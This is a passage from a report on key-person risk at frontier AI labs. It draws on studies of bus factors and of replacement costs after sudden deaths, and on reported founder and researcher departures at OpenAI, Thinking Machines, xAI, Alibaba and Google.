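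Code written mostly by AI poses a deeper problem, because authorship may no longer show who understands the code. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, looked at public code files that linked to the ChatGPT conversations behind them, and found that developers had copied an average of 39% of the code from ChatGPT. They then took 24 well-known projects and withheld credit for that share of the lines developers had added, in 10% to 50% of the files. Of the 120 bus factors they calculated, 86 fell, typically by two people, and one rose. The simulation shows that the bus factor is sensitive to who gets credit for code, but it can't show that developers understand copied code less well, because the researchers assumed that from the start.

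Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, goes further and argues that AI has made all such measures invalid. When an AI agent writes a module and a person accepts it, the record looks the same whether that person studied every line or none. Wheeler concludes that no adjustment to the formula can fix this, because the record no longer contains information about who understands the code. That conclusion is too strong, because people who accept a lot of code in one area may still tend to understand it better than those who have never touched it. Wheeler has no new data on this, and admits that a test must wait until someone builds a good measure of understanding.

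*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that early users of coding agents still decided what the software should do, planned its design and judged the results, even when the agent did most of the work. Developers who work this way may understand a system well, but its change history won't show which of them do. Some AI labs already report that AI writes much of their code, so a bus factor calculated from their code history could be too high or too low. It could even be above zero when the true value is zero, because several people approved a piece of code that none of them understands.

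A table of functions avoids much of this problem because it lists who can do each job, regardless of who or what wrote the code, but its usefulness depends on accurate entries. Wheeler suggests looking at what people can demonstrate, such as predicting how a system will behave in a new situation, finding where a change needs to go, or explaining the reasons for the design. A lab could require such a demonstration before adding a name to the table, although Wheeler warns that people can sometimes pass these tests without real understanding.

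### Whether labs publish a figure

It is unclear whether any frontier AI lab publishes a bus factor for its training teams, let alone an access bus factor. The studies of how well the measure works cover open-source projects and a few projects at JetBrains, so they don't show how low the figure is at an AI lab. Even ordinary software companies seldom tell staff the number. Only 19% of the engineers in Jabrayilzade and colleagues' survey had ever been told the bus factor of a project they worked on, although 63% had worked in the past year on at least one project they felt was at high risk.

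A lab would have reasons to keep the figure private, since a list of the people it can't lose would help rivals recruit and spies choose targets. Some of the engineers also worried about its effects inside a company. One feared that key engineers who saw it might feel irreplaceable, which could damage their relationships with colleagues and their employer. This engineer suggested showing the overall results only to management.

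## What is lost when a key person leaves: evidence from other fields

A bus factor counts the people a project cannot lose, but it doesn't measure how much damage their loss would do. Of two labs with the same bus factor, one may find a successor within a month and the other may lose a year's work. Replacement cost measures that damage until others do the work as well as the person who left. It includes finding and training a successor, the work that nobody does in the meantime, and any extra pay needed to keep the remaining staff.

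### Rare skill and knowledge of one organisation

Since the work of Gary Becker in the 1960s, economists have distinguished skills that are useful to many employers from knowledge that is useful to only one. The ability to work out why a large training run is failing is a general skill that any rival lab would pay for. Knowing which parts of the lab's own training software tend to break, and which colleague to ask about each, is organisation-specific knowledge, and a rival with different software and staff has little use for it.

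A researcher's pay is a poor guide to the cost of replacing them, as two invented examples show. Mara's skill at pretraining is worth $5 million a year to any of four labs, so competition pushes her pay close to $5 million. If she resigns and an equally good researcher is available, her lab pays the successor the same and loses little beyond the cost of the search. Idris maintains software that his lab wrote for itself. His work is worth $3 million a year there but only $600,000 elsewhere, because he would have to learn another system first, so the lab can keep him for a little over $600,000. If he resigns, the lab is worse off by up to $2.4 million a year until somebody else learns the software, even though he earns only about an eighth of what Mara does.

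A high salary shows that several employers want a person, but not how much the current employer would lose if that person left. A venture capitalist writes in *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, that standout AI researchers get packages of $5 million or more a year. Such offers are good evidence that labs consider these researchers' general skills rare. A rival may also be paying for what a recruit knows about another lab's secret methods, but that lab still has those methods after the recruit leaves.

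General skill can still be expensive to replace. If nobody as good as Mara is looking for a job, her lab has to outbid a competitor for someone, train a less experienced person or do without. The cost of replacing her then depends on how many people are as skilled as she is, while the cost of replacing Idris depends on how many colleagues have learned his system. A lab can teach his system to more colleagues fairly quickly, but it has much less control over how many people have Mara's level of skill.

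### Why economists study deaths

Comparing organisations before and after somebody resigned would give misleading answers. Good people often leave because the organisation is already in trouble, so its later decline may have little to do with their absence. Employers also push out people they don't value, whose loss may do no harm. Economists therefore study sudden deaths, which seldom have anything to do with how the organisation was performing. They match each firm or scientist that lost someone this way with a similar one that didn't, check that the two had been developing in the same way, and measure the gap that opens afterwards.

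These studies of deaths may understate the competitive damage when someone resigns from an AI lab, because a dead expert doesn't join a rival, persuade colleagues to follow or start a competing company. They may also overstate the loss of know-how, because a sudden death leaves no time for a handover and nobody can ring the person later with a question.

### What small firms lose

The broadest evidence comes from Germany. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used social security records from 1975 to 2011 to find about 34,000 firms with fewer than 30 employees where a worker had died unexpectedly, excluding deaths of workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. The surviving colleagues' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and their combined earnings over five years were about €4,241 higher. Their pay would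 not have changed if the firms could easily have hired equivalent workers, so the firms were paying to keep people who had become harder to do without. The rises went mostly to colleagues in the same occupation as the worker who died, and they were larger where few outsiders had the skills the firm had lost.

Using an economic model, Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacement costs must be 65% to 278% of the dead worker's annual salary to explain these pay rises, or about eight months' to two and three-quarter years' pay. Employer surveys usually put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay, but they leave out the cost of keeping other staff and the loss of what the worker knew about the firm. The larger figures depend on the model, since the pay rises themselves were small. Jäger and colleagues also estimate that when a firm has to hire quickly, each extra hire costs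 more than the last. By that reasoning, losing three people at once costs more than three times as much as losing one, which matters for labs whose senior researchers leave in groups.

The harm from losing someone can depend as much on when they joined as on what they do. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (*Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, 2023) studied about 25,000 US companies that started between 1990 and 2015 and lost a member of the original team to an early death. They counted the owner or the best-paid staff as founders and everyone else on the first year's payroll as early joiners. Losing an early joiner cut employment and revenue by about 6% each, and the gap remained ten years later. The damage from losing someone hired in the second year disappeared within two to three years.

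Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to organisation capital, the routines, norms and tacit knowledge that set one company apart from another. Staff create much of it in the first year, and in their view it stays with the people who created it. Their opening example fits this view less clearly. Marissa Mayer joined Google in 1999 as a junior programmer, shaped its home page and left in 2012 to run Yahoo. Google kept the home page, so by then much of what she had contributed no longer depended on her.

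Founders matter even more. Becker and Hvide (2022) found in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* that sales at larger start-ups fell by about 60% on average after a founder died, and that the damage lasted. Small start-ups were more likely to close. The data covered 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015 (Monash University, *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*). Becker and Hvide defined a founder as anyone who initially held at least 10% of a firm, and nearly 1,500 founders died.

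Any change of manager is disruptive, so the drop after a founder's death might have come from the handover. Becker and Hvide tested this by comparing the deaths of founders who managed their firms with the deaths of managers who had not founded theirs. They found that the founders' deaths did more harm and concluded that the founders themselves were special. However, a founder's death usually also changes who owns part of the firm, unlike a researcher's resignation.

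All these firms were young, small or both. One death removes more than 3% of the workforce in a company of 30 and a fifth in a company of five, so some of the loss comes simply from losing a large share of the staff.

### Star scientists and the colleagues they leave behind

Academic research is closer to the work of an AI lab than most of what small firms do. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States by their funding, citations, patents and honours. Of these, 112 had died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. The researchers compared 5,267 coauthors of those 112 with similar scientists whose elite coauthors had lived. After an elite scientist died, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal prominence, fell by 5% to 8%. The fall became statistically significant only after three or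 four years, and the researchers found no sign of recovery.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas nobody else could supply. The steepest falls were among coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's own. Patronage did not seem to be the main loss, because coauthors of stars who sat on grant panels suffered no more than others. Only about 12% of the coauthors worked at the same institution as the star, and on average the two had last published together nine years before the death. The study therefore measures a star's influence on a field better than it measures the loss to an employer.

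In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. Within two years physics, chemistry and mathematics had lost between 13% and 18% of their scientists, including Albert Einstein. Some departments lost several people and others lost nobody. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) compares the scientists who stayed at both kinds of department from 1925 to 1938 and finds that losing colleagues, even very good ones, did not make them less productive.

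In one exception, reported in Waldinger's 2008 draft of the same study, losing an average coauthor cut a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years. This result isn't in the abstract of the 2012 article, so it deserves less weight. It also conflicts with the American study, where recent collaborators suffered little more than others. If the German pattern holds for AI, a departure would hurt the few people who worked directly with the researcher and hardly affect the rest of the lab.

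A university also loses the work the dismissed people would have produced. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely output varies), and that the drop persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to wartime bombing lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. These results fit with the earlier one if the remaining scientists carried on as before and the universities failed to hire equally good replacements. But the regime had barred many of the best candidates, so the lasting damage may be due as much to those restrictions as to how hard the scientists would otherwise have been to replace.

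The comparison between people and buildings may not hold for AI research, which needs enormous amounts of computing power. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) summarises a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment published substantially less, and the effect persisted. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out in *The returns to physical capital* that ordinary equipment is easier to replace because it is readily for sale. A large training cluster is more like specialised equipment, since few organisations have one and building another takes a long time. It also stays at the lab when a researcher leaves.

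Losing a star can even help other people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* covers 452 eminent scientists who died early. Their collaborators published less afterwards, but outsiders published more in the same subfields, apparently because they had been reluctant to challenge the star. In a lab that relies on one senior person's taste, other ideas might likewise get more consideration after that person leaves. The evidence comes from whole fields, though, and outsiders can enter a scientific field more easily than they can join a company.

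### When a project loses everyone who matters

In a 2019 study of open-source software, Avelino and colleagues identified 128 popular projects that recovered after losing their whole core team. Of these, 64% attracted a new main developer within a year and another 23% in the second year. In just over half of the 128 projects, everyone who stepped in had contributed before the core team left. The new developers most often said they stepped in because they used the software themselves.

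Avelino and colleagues found that most of the open-source projects in their study that lost their core team didn't recover, even though anyone could read all the code. They suggest that taking over a project requires time, skill and familiarity with the subject. Another reason, according to one developer, is that nobody has the authority to tell volunteers what to work on. A company can appoint a successor and pay them during the months it takes to learn the project. At least two respondents thought losing core developers mattered less for projects with a company behind them. Avelino and colleagues warn against applying their results to closed-source software.

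The evidence is also mixed on whether a larger team protects a project. In the 2019 study, the projects that recovered were younger and had somewhat fewer developers than those that didn't. Nourry and colleagues, who included many less popular projects, found that the surviving projects were older and had more contributors.

### How many people can build a frontier model

The best-known figure for AI is secondhand. The venture capitalist writing for Brookings recalls an accomplished AI technologist once telling him that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He doesn't name the technologist or say when they spoke, and nothing suggests that the number came from a count. People he spoke to at several labs agreed with his general argument that AI researchers have unusual power, but he doesn't say they confirmed the number.

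He also qualifies the figure, writing that it has grown as AI research has become more popular and open-source models have spread, but that very few people can push the frontier forward. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't imply that any lab has a bus factor of 1. He names eight companies with teams building such models, and 100 people spread evenly among them would come to about a dozen each. An uneven spread would leave some labs much more exposed than others. It is also unclear what "know how" means when hundreds of people build a model together. Perhaps nobody now knows the whole process, and each lab depends on a different specialist for every part.

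In a 2025 video about the training of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked some of the staff who had built it how small a team could retrain GPT-4, released in 2023, with everything the company had learned and built since. Alex Paino, who had worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people, which seems to support the idea that very few people matter. Altman contrasted this with GPT-4.5, which had taken hundreds of people.

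Paino estimated how many people the job needs, while the technologist estimated how many could do it. If a job needs six people, a lab with sixty who could do it can lose most of them and still do the work, but a lab with only six might have to stop after losing one. Paino's estimate doesn't distinguish between these cases. It does suggest that OpenAI had turned much of what hundreds of people once worked out into software, records and routine, since otherwise a handful of people couldn't repeat it. That is evidence against key-person dependence for older models, but the estimate is one insider's guess, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have tested it by giving five people the job.

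Both remarks are partly out of date. GPT-4 is several generations behind the frontier, and open training guides published since have made the basic craft easier to learn. Neither development shows how many people understand the newest methods at the largest scale, and nobody appears to have published a careful count to replace either figure.

### What carries over to a large AI lab

Premise 2 is that few people at any one lab hold the essential know-how. The studies of deaths can't test it, because they measure the damage from a loss, not how many people could have replaced the person who died. The two remarks about AI are weak evidence, and they concern different things. Paino's remark suggests that premise 2 is probably false for models a lab trained several years ago. It could still be true of a method that a small group invented last month, until the group teaches it to others or builds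 it into the lab's software. How long that takes is therefore important, but outsiders can't determine it.

Premise 3, that these people are costly to replace, has better support. Replacing even ordinary workers at small German firms cost far more than the employers' hiring bills, and the cost was higher where the right skills were scarce. Both findings should apply to AI labs, which compete for a small pool of specialists and run software that outsiders have never seen.

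The sizes of these effects carry over less easily to AI labs. The 6% loss after an early joiner's death and the 60% loss after a founder's come from firms where one person was a large part of the business. A lab with hundreds of researchers can divide a departing researcher's work among the others, and the evidence from German universities suggests that most colleagues would be no less productive. Early joiners at AI labs may still know things that later recruits don't, but Choi and colleagues followed companies for only ten years and left mature firms to future research.

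Heavy spending on computing can push the cost of a departure back up. If the German range applied to a researcher on $5 million a year, replacement would cost between about $3 million and $14 million, although the workers in that study earned only about €27,000 on average. That is much less than the cost of a training run, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to the Brookings commentary. But if the researcher's absence led the team to waste a twentieth of a $500 million run, the lab would lose $25 million on that mistake alone. If the same person left between runs, the lab might lose very little.

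Some losses would be hard to notice. The fall in output among the star scientists' coauthors took three or four years to become clear, and an AI lab may release several models in that time. A lab that lost its best source of ideas could seem fine while it used up the ideas it already had, and its managers might blame the later slowdown on something else.

Premise 3 is most plausible for someone who joined early, understands systems that only this lab uses, and leaves in the middle of a training run. It is much less plausible for a highly paid expert whose methods several colleagues already know, even though only the expert's departure would make the news.

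## Founder and senior researcher departures at AI labs

Frontier AI labs have lost founders and heads of research often enough to allow a rough test of premise 3, that key people are costly to replace. The evidence is weaker than that from the studies of sudden deaths, because there are only a handful of cases, journalists got many of the details from anonymous sources, and there is no otherwise identical lab that kept its people to compare against. News reports usually establish who left, what they had run and who went with them, but rarely mention when a lab closed anyone's accounts.

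The most convenient measure of the models themselves is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates it by combining results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The highest score of any model has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model seven points below the best is roughly six months behind.

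### The group that founded Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with several colleagues to start a new project. He had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. His sister Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy, also left, as did Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. The group founded Anthropic in 2021. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* attributes the split to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models.

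OpenAI kept releasing models over the next year or so, including Codex, which writes computer code, and InstructGPT, an early product of reinforcement learning from human feedback. But GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, which had followed GPT-2 by about fifteen months. The departures may have caused some of the longer gap, but GPT-4 was also a far larger project that needed more computing power. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, then spent months testing and adjusting it before the release in March 2023.

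GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year, which Epoch AI says is longer than any later model has. OpenAI had therefore built the world's best model without several of the people behind GPT-3.

The departures also hurt OpenAI by creating a competitor. OpenAI replaced the people who left, but they founded Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in early 2024, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* recounts. That was about three years after the split, so anyone judging the damage after twelve months would have missed most of it.

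### OpenAI's departures of 2024

OpenAI lost much of its research leadership between May and September 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left in May, six months after backing the board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive. John Schulman, another co-founder and a leader of the post-training work, left for Anthropic in August. On 25 September, chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president who also led post-training, announced that they were leaving.

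Verdict reports that Murati brought about 20 former OpenAI employees to Thinking Machines Lab, the company she founded in February 2025. Schulman became its chief scientist and Zoph its chief technology officer. A lab that treated these resignations as independent events would have badly underestimated the chance of losing both leaders of post-training within two months.

The scores show no obvious gap:

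| Date | Event | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sutskever leaves OpenAI | |
| June 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| August 2024 | Schulman leaves OpenAI | |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-mini | 136.6 |
| 25 September 2024 | Murati, McGrew and Zoph announce their departures | |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 | 142.7 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |
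| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 150 |

OpenAI's best score rose by about 13 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, close to the general rate of 14 points a year. The comparison is partly circular, because OpenAI's models set most of the records Epoch AI uses to calculate that rate. Still, Google led for only about two weeks in the spring of 2025 before o3 overtook it.

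Release dates are also a poor guide to who built a model. OpenAI had released o1-mini and was already testing o1 when Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned, so people who had left by the end of the year contributed to both models. The scores of o3 and GPT-5 are better evidence of what the successors of those people could do. Even those scores may come too early to show a loss of new ideas, which took three or four years to become visible among the colleagues of star scientists who died.

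Progress was also speeding up across the field. The best ECI score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, a month before Sutskever left. Epoch AI links this to labs' greater use of reinforcement learning and to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A lab that had lost some of its ability could still have set records while methods were improving so quickly at every lab.

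OpenAI, however, had capable successors who already knew its systems. Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4, succeeded Sutskever, and Mark Chen, another long-serving researcher, took charge of research after McGrew left. OpenAI had also lost two leaders of post-training, yet much of its progress over the following year came from reinforcement learning, a closely related area. That is hard to explain unless many others understood the work.

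### Thinking Machines Lab from January 2026

Thinking Machines soon had its own losses. Co-founders Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, as did Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*). Within a day there were reports that at least two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had already gone to Meta. That summer Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* relays a report that she too was rejoining OpenAI.

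Murati quickly named a new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, a creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch who had recently joined from Meta. It is difficult for outsiders to judge whether he and the remaining staff made up for the losses, because when Zoph left, the company had no large model of its own with an ECI score to compare later models against. It had published research and released one product, Tinker, which helps customers adapt openly available models.

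The losses came at a bad time for the company's finances. It had raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, and was reportedly seeking more at $50 billion. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, might have seen a chance to disrupt that fundraising. This is one person's speculation, but investors had backed the company largely because of its founders, so losing them could make money harder to raise even if others could do their jobs.

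The same researcher said the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Kahn and Goldman also suggest that young labs struggle to obtain enough computing power, and that unclear product plans had frustrated some staff. If so, the problems that led people to leave Thinking Machines may also have made it hard to replace them.

Zoph's exit comes closest to showing what access a departing lab leader has. Simo wrote to OpenAI's staff that Zoph told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving and that she fired him that Wednesday. Simo also said publicly that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. If that is right, Zoph was discussing a job with a competitor for weeks while he was still his lab's chief technology officer. No report establishes which systems he could reach during that time, or when the lab closed his accounts.

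The reason for Zoph's dismissal is disputed. Murati told staff it was for poor performance and speaking with competitors, according to a source quoted by Woo and Palazzolo in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*. Another report cited "unethical conduct". Gizmodo reports that people close to the company claim Zoph shared confidential information with rivals. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Simo wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him.

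### xAI loses every founder except Musk

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 11 February 2026 that six had left. Kyle Kosic, who left for OpenAI in 2024, had overseen infrastructure. Tony Wu had led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba had led research and safety. The other three were Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin and Greg Yang. At least six other researchers had announced their departures in the previous few weeks.

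The remaining five had left by the end of March. They included Manuel Kroiss, who had led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen, who coordinated work across the company for Musk. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk's xAI founding team fully exits* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting, links the departures to the reorganisation that followed xAI's merger with SpaceX in February. Musk wrote in March that xAI had not been built properly the first time and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

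If Musk was pushing people out as part of a rebuild, their departures don't show that the company lost anyone it considered essential. But people may have left because they disliked the merger or expected the rebuild to fail, and Musk had an obvious reason to describe the losses as his own plan. It is unclear from the reports how many founders resigned voluntarily.

xAI did not stop releasing models, and Grok 4.6 appeared in August 2026. In the same month Musk reportedly told staff at a newly acquired company that xAI had "fallen behind". Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, takes the account from The Information, which had it from five anonymous insiders. The remark doesn't show that the exits caused the lag. Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* described xAI in March as already behind OpenAI and Anthropic in scale and number of users, and the company had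 been cutting staff as well as losing them. SpaceX later laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and video, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

Musk looked outside for replacements. By late March xAI had hired nearly a dozen people, including Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two senior leaders from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. In August SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. That month Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that buying their company was his way of catching up. The price covered a business with products and customers, so it is not the cost of replacing eleven founders. But Musk was prepared to spend that much to improve his position in AI coding, and he did not rely on his remaining staff to do it.

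### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion when it bought the company. SpaceX then went public on 12 June, raising $75 billion. Four days later SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about SpaceX's S-1, the registration document for the share sale.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports SOC's complaint that the 3 June version of SpaceX's IPO filing did not disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, or include Musk's post about rebuilding the company. SOC also found no discussion of whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for impairment, a significant and unexpected fall in their value.

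SpaceX acknowledged in the filing that its AI work was still going through "changes in personnel" and reorganisation, and it warned that absorbing an acquired business is difficult and expensive. It was much more specific about Musk. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the company called him the "driving force" behind its success and listed its reliance on him as a risk, although it carried no key person insurance, which pays a company if it loses someone vital. The filing did not mention the loss of the person who had led pretraining at the AI lab SpaceX had just bought.

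Fuller disclosure would have included the dates of the exits, the jobs involved and the names of any successors, which would have made it possible to judge whether a team had lost its only expert. A published impairment test would have added the company's own view of whether its AI business had lost value. A public document is unlikely to come much closer to a replacement cost. But the test could not have isolated the cost of losing the founders, because xAI also owned the social network X, and a badly run reorganisation could have reduced the value of the business even if all eleven founders had stayed.

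The complaint is only an allegation. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and was already a critic of the company. In May it had urged the SEC to examine SpaceX's finances and its transactions with Musk's other ventures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Financials Flagged as Concern to SEC by Advocacy Group* (2026). The SEC declined to comment on a specific company, and SpaceX did not immediately respond. The press had also covered the exits widely, so an attentive investor could have known about them.

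### The head of Alibaba's Qwen models

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, Alibaba's main family of AI models, announced in March 2026 that he was stepping down. He gave no reason. He had worked on general-purpose models at Alibaba since 2022 and had overseen their open-source release. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.5% in Hong Kong after the news, according to NDTV's *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down*.

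The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* cites a Chinese report that several core team members followed him out of the company, including Binyuan Hui, who worked on the coding models, and Bowen Yu, who worked on post-training. Some younger researchers reportedly quit on the same day. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set up a task force to oversee the models and led it with two senior colleagues. One was Zhou Jingren, who had helped build the model team from its beginnings.

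That arrangement didn't last either. On 8 June Alibaba made Zhou Jingren its chief scientist, put him in charge of a new research institute, and reorganised the model teams into a division reporting directly to Wu. Five days later TMTPost's *据报道，阿里首席科学家周靖人已提交离职申请*, a short news item, relayed reports that Zhou had submitted his resignation. Alibaba had not commented on the reports.

Alibaba eventually promoted Liu Dayiheng, one of its senior AI researchers, to head the Qwen language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. They said that this made the leadership clearer after several rounds of reorganisation. Alibaba had an internal successor, but seems to have taken months to settle who was in charge. Rumours continued, and in late November Alibaba denied that its post-training chief, Zhou Hao, had left and said it would sue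 the online publisher of the rumour, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

It is too early to say how Lin's departure affected the models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. With that much variation, only a large slowdown at Alibaba would be noticeable. A shortage of computing power could also slow the company. Lin had told a forum in January that his team was "stretched thin" and used most of its resources just to meet delivery demands, while OpenAI devoted a massive amount of computing power to research.

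### Noam Shazeer leaves Google twice

In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back one of its founders, Noam Shazeer, according to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer* (2026). Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. He and a colleague, Daniel de Freitas, left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI after Google decided not to release a chatbot he had worked on. When he returned, he became a technical lead of Google's Gemini models.

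The $2.7 billion covered the licence and the return of Shazeer and some of his colleagues. Shazeer reportedly made between $750 million and $1 billion from the deal as a large shareholder in Character.AI, so even that amount reflects his stake in the company as well as his knowledge.

Google's models improved quickly after Noam Shazeer returned. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the ECI lead in the spring of 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 that November. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Noam Shazeer* (2026) notes that he has been credited as a key figure in Gemini's catching up with ChatGPT. He may deserve that credit, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. Google had already started Gemini, had enormous computing resources, and had two technical leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, whom he joined. Google's earlier lag behind OpenAI also doesn't show what it lost when he left in 2021, because its reluctance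 to release a chatbot, which led him to leave, would have slowed it anyway.

Shazeer announced on 18 June 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI, less than two years after the expensive deal that brought him back to Google. Chang (2026), in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, reports that he will research ways of building models. In the same month John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein structures, left Google for Anthropic. In its public reply to Shazeer's news, Google thanked him but didn't name anyone to take over his work. A comparison of Gemini before and after Shazeer's second departure will mean little before the summer of 2027, and perhaps not even then, because models released in the first few months will include his work.

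### Replaceable people or expensive replacements

OpenAI and xAI continued to release models after their research leaders left. One possible reason is that enough of their colleagues already knew the work to replace them. Another is that labs have the money and computing power to attract new key people, in which case they still depend on a few rare experts.

OpenAI in 2024 is the best evidence that a lab can replace senior researchers. It had successors for its chief scientist and head of research, and they kept its scores rising at about the usual rate. Alibaba also found its new Qwen lead among its own staff, but the change was more disruptive and its results are not yet clear. Much of what a lab needs, including its software, records and computing clusters, stays behind when someone leaves.

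Google's payment for Character.AI, Musk's purchase of Cursor and Meta's behaviour fit better with the idea that money buys new key people. Verdict reports that Meta tried and failed to acquire Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, and then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross. It adds that Meta reportedly did much the same with Thinking Machines and Tulloch. Kahn and Goldman point out that younger companies often can't match the cash pay or computing clusters of established ones.

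OpenAI's recovery fits that idea as well. A week after Murati resigned, the company closed a $6.6 billion funding round, and it later hired back Zoph and Metz. OpenAI's new leaders had far more money and computing power than its leaders of a few years earlier. Without a comparison lab that lost similar people but did not receive such investment, there is no way to tell how much of OpenAI's progress came from the depth of its staff and how much from its budget.

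Money doesn't always keep researchers or make up for losing them, either. Google spent heavily on Shazeer and kept him for less than two years. Meta recruited leading researchers with very large pay packages, and Axios reports that several of them soon left, some for OpenAI. xAI had money and hired quickly, but its owner still thought it was behind five months after the last founder left.

Know-how also spreads between labs. In the period The Decoder covers, the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4, and a typical model held first place for about seven weeks. So many changes would be surprising if each lab relied on methods that rivals couldn't learn or match. A lab that loses an expert can learn from published research and from recruits, which makes any one expert easier to do without, even when neither the lab's staff nor its recruits know everything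 that person knew.

The answer probably depends on how many people at the lab had learned the work before anyone left. OpenAI and Alibaba appointed existing employees. Thinking Machines gave Zoph's job to a recent recruit, while xAI, whose whole founding team was leaving, turned to Cursor's leaders. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, but these cases are consistent with the lasting damage that young firms suffered after an early employee's death. Premise 3 therefore looks weaker for a large established lab than for a small new one, at least when the person leaving is a manager whose deputies know the job.

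These cases are fairly good evidence that a large lab can survive losing famous leaders, but poor evidence about its dependence on less visible specialists. Journalists report on founders and executives, whose value to a lab may lie in choosing directions, recruiting or raising money. The only person who knows how to repair a piece of training software could be an engineer few outsiders have heard of. If that engineer's departure delayed a training run by two months, the public would probably see a late release without knowing the cause.

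A better test would need a lab that lost its main researchers while it was short of money and had scored models from before and after. Thinking Machines had no scored model when its departures began. H Company, a French start-up that raised $220 million, lost three of its five co-founders, according to Verdict, but no one has published a comparison of its models before and after. Labs could run a much better test with their own data, because they know which projects slowed down, who took over each task and how long that took.

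### How the leavers' access ended

Almost nothing is public about how these labs withdrew access. Geo News' *Elon Musk lost every xAI cofounder* has the most direct statement, that xAI "abruptly cut off" Nordeen from its systems, but it gives no source. Mint reports that his employee badge on X had disappeared, but the badge is a profile label, and its removal doesn't show whether he could still reach xAI's code or models.

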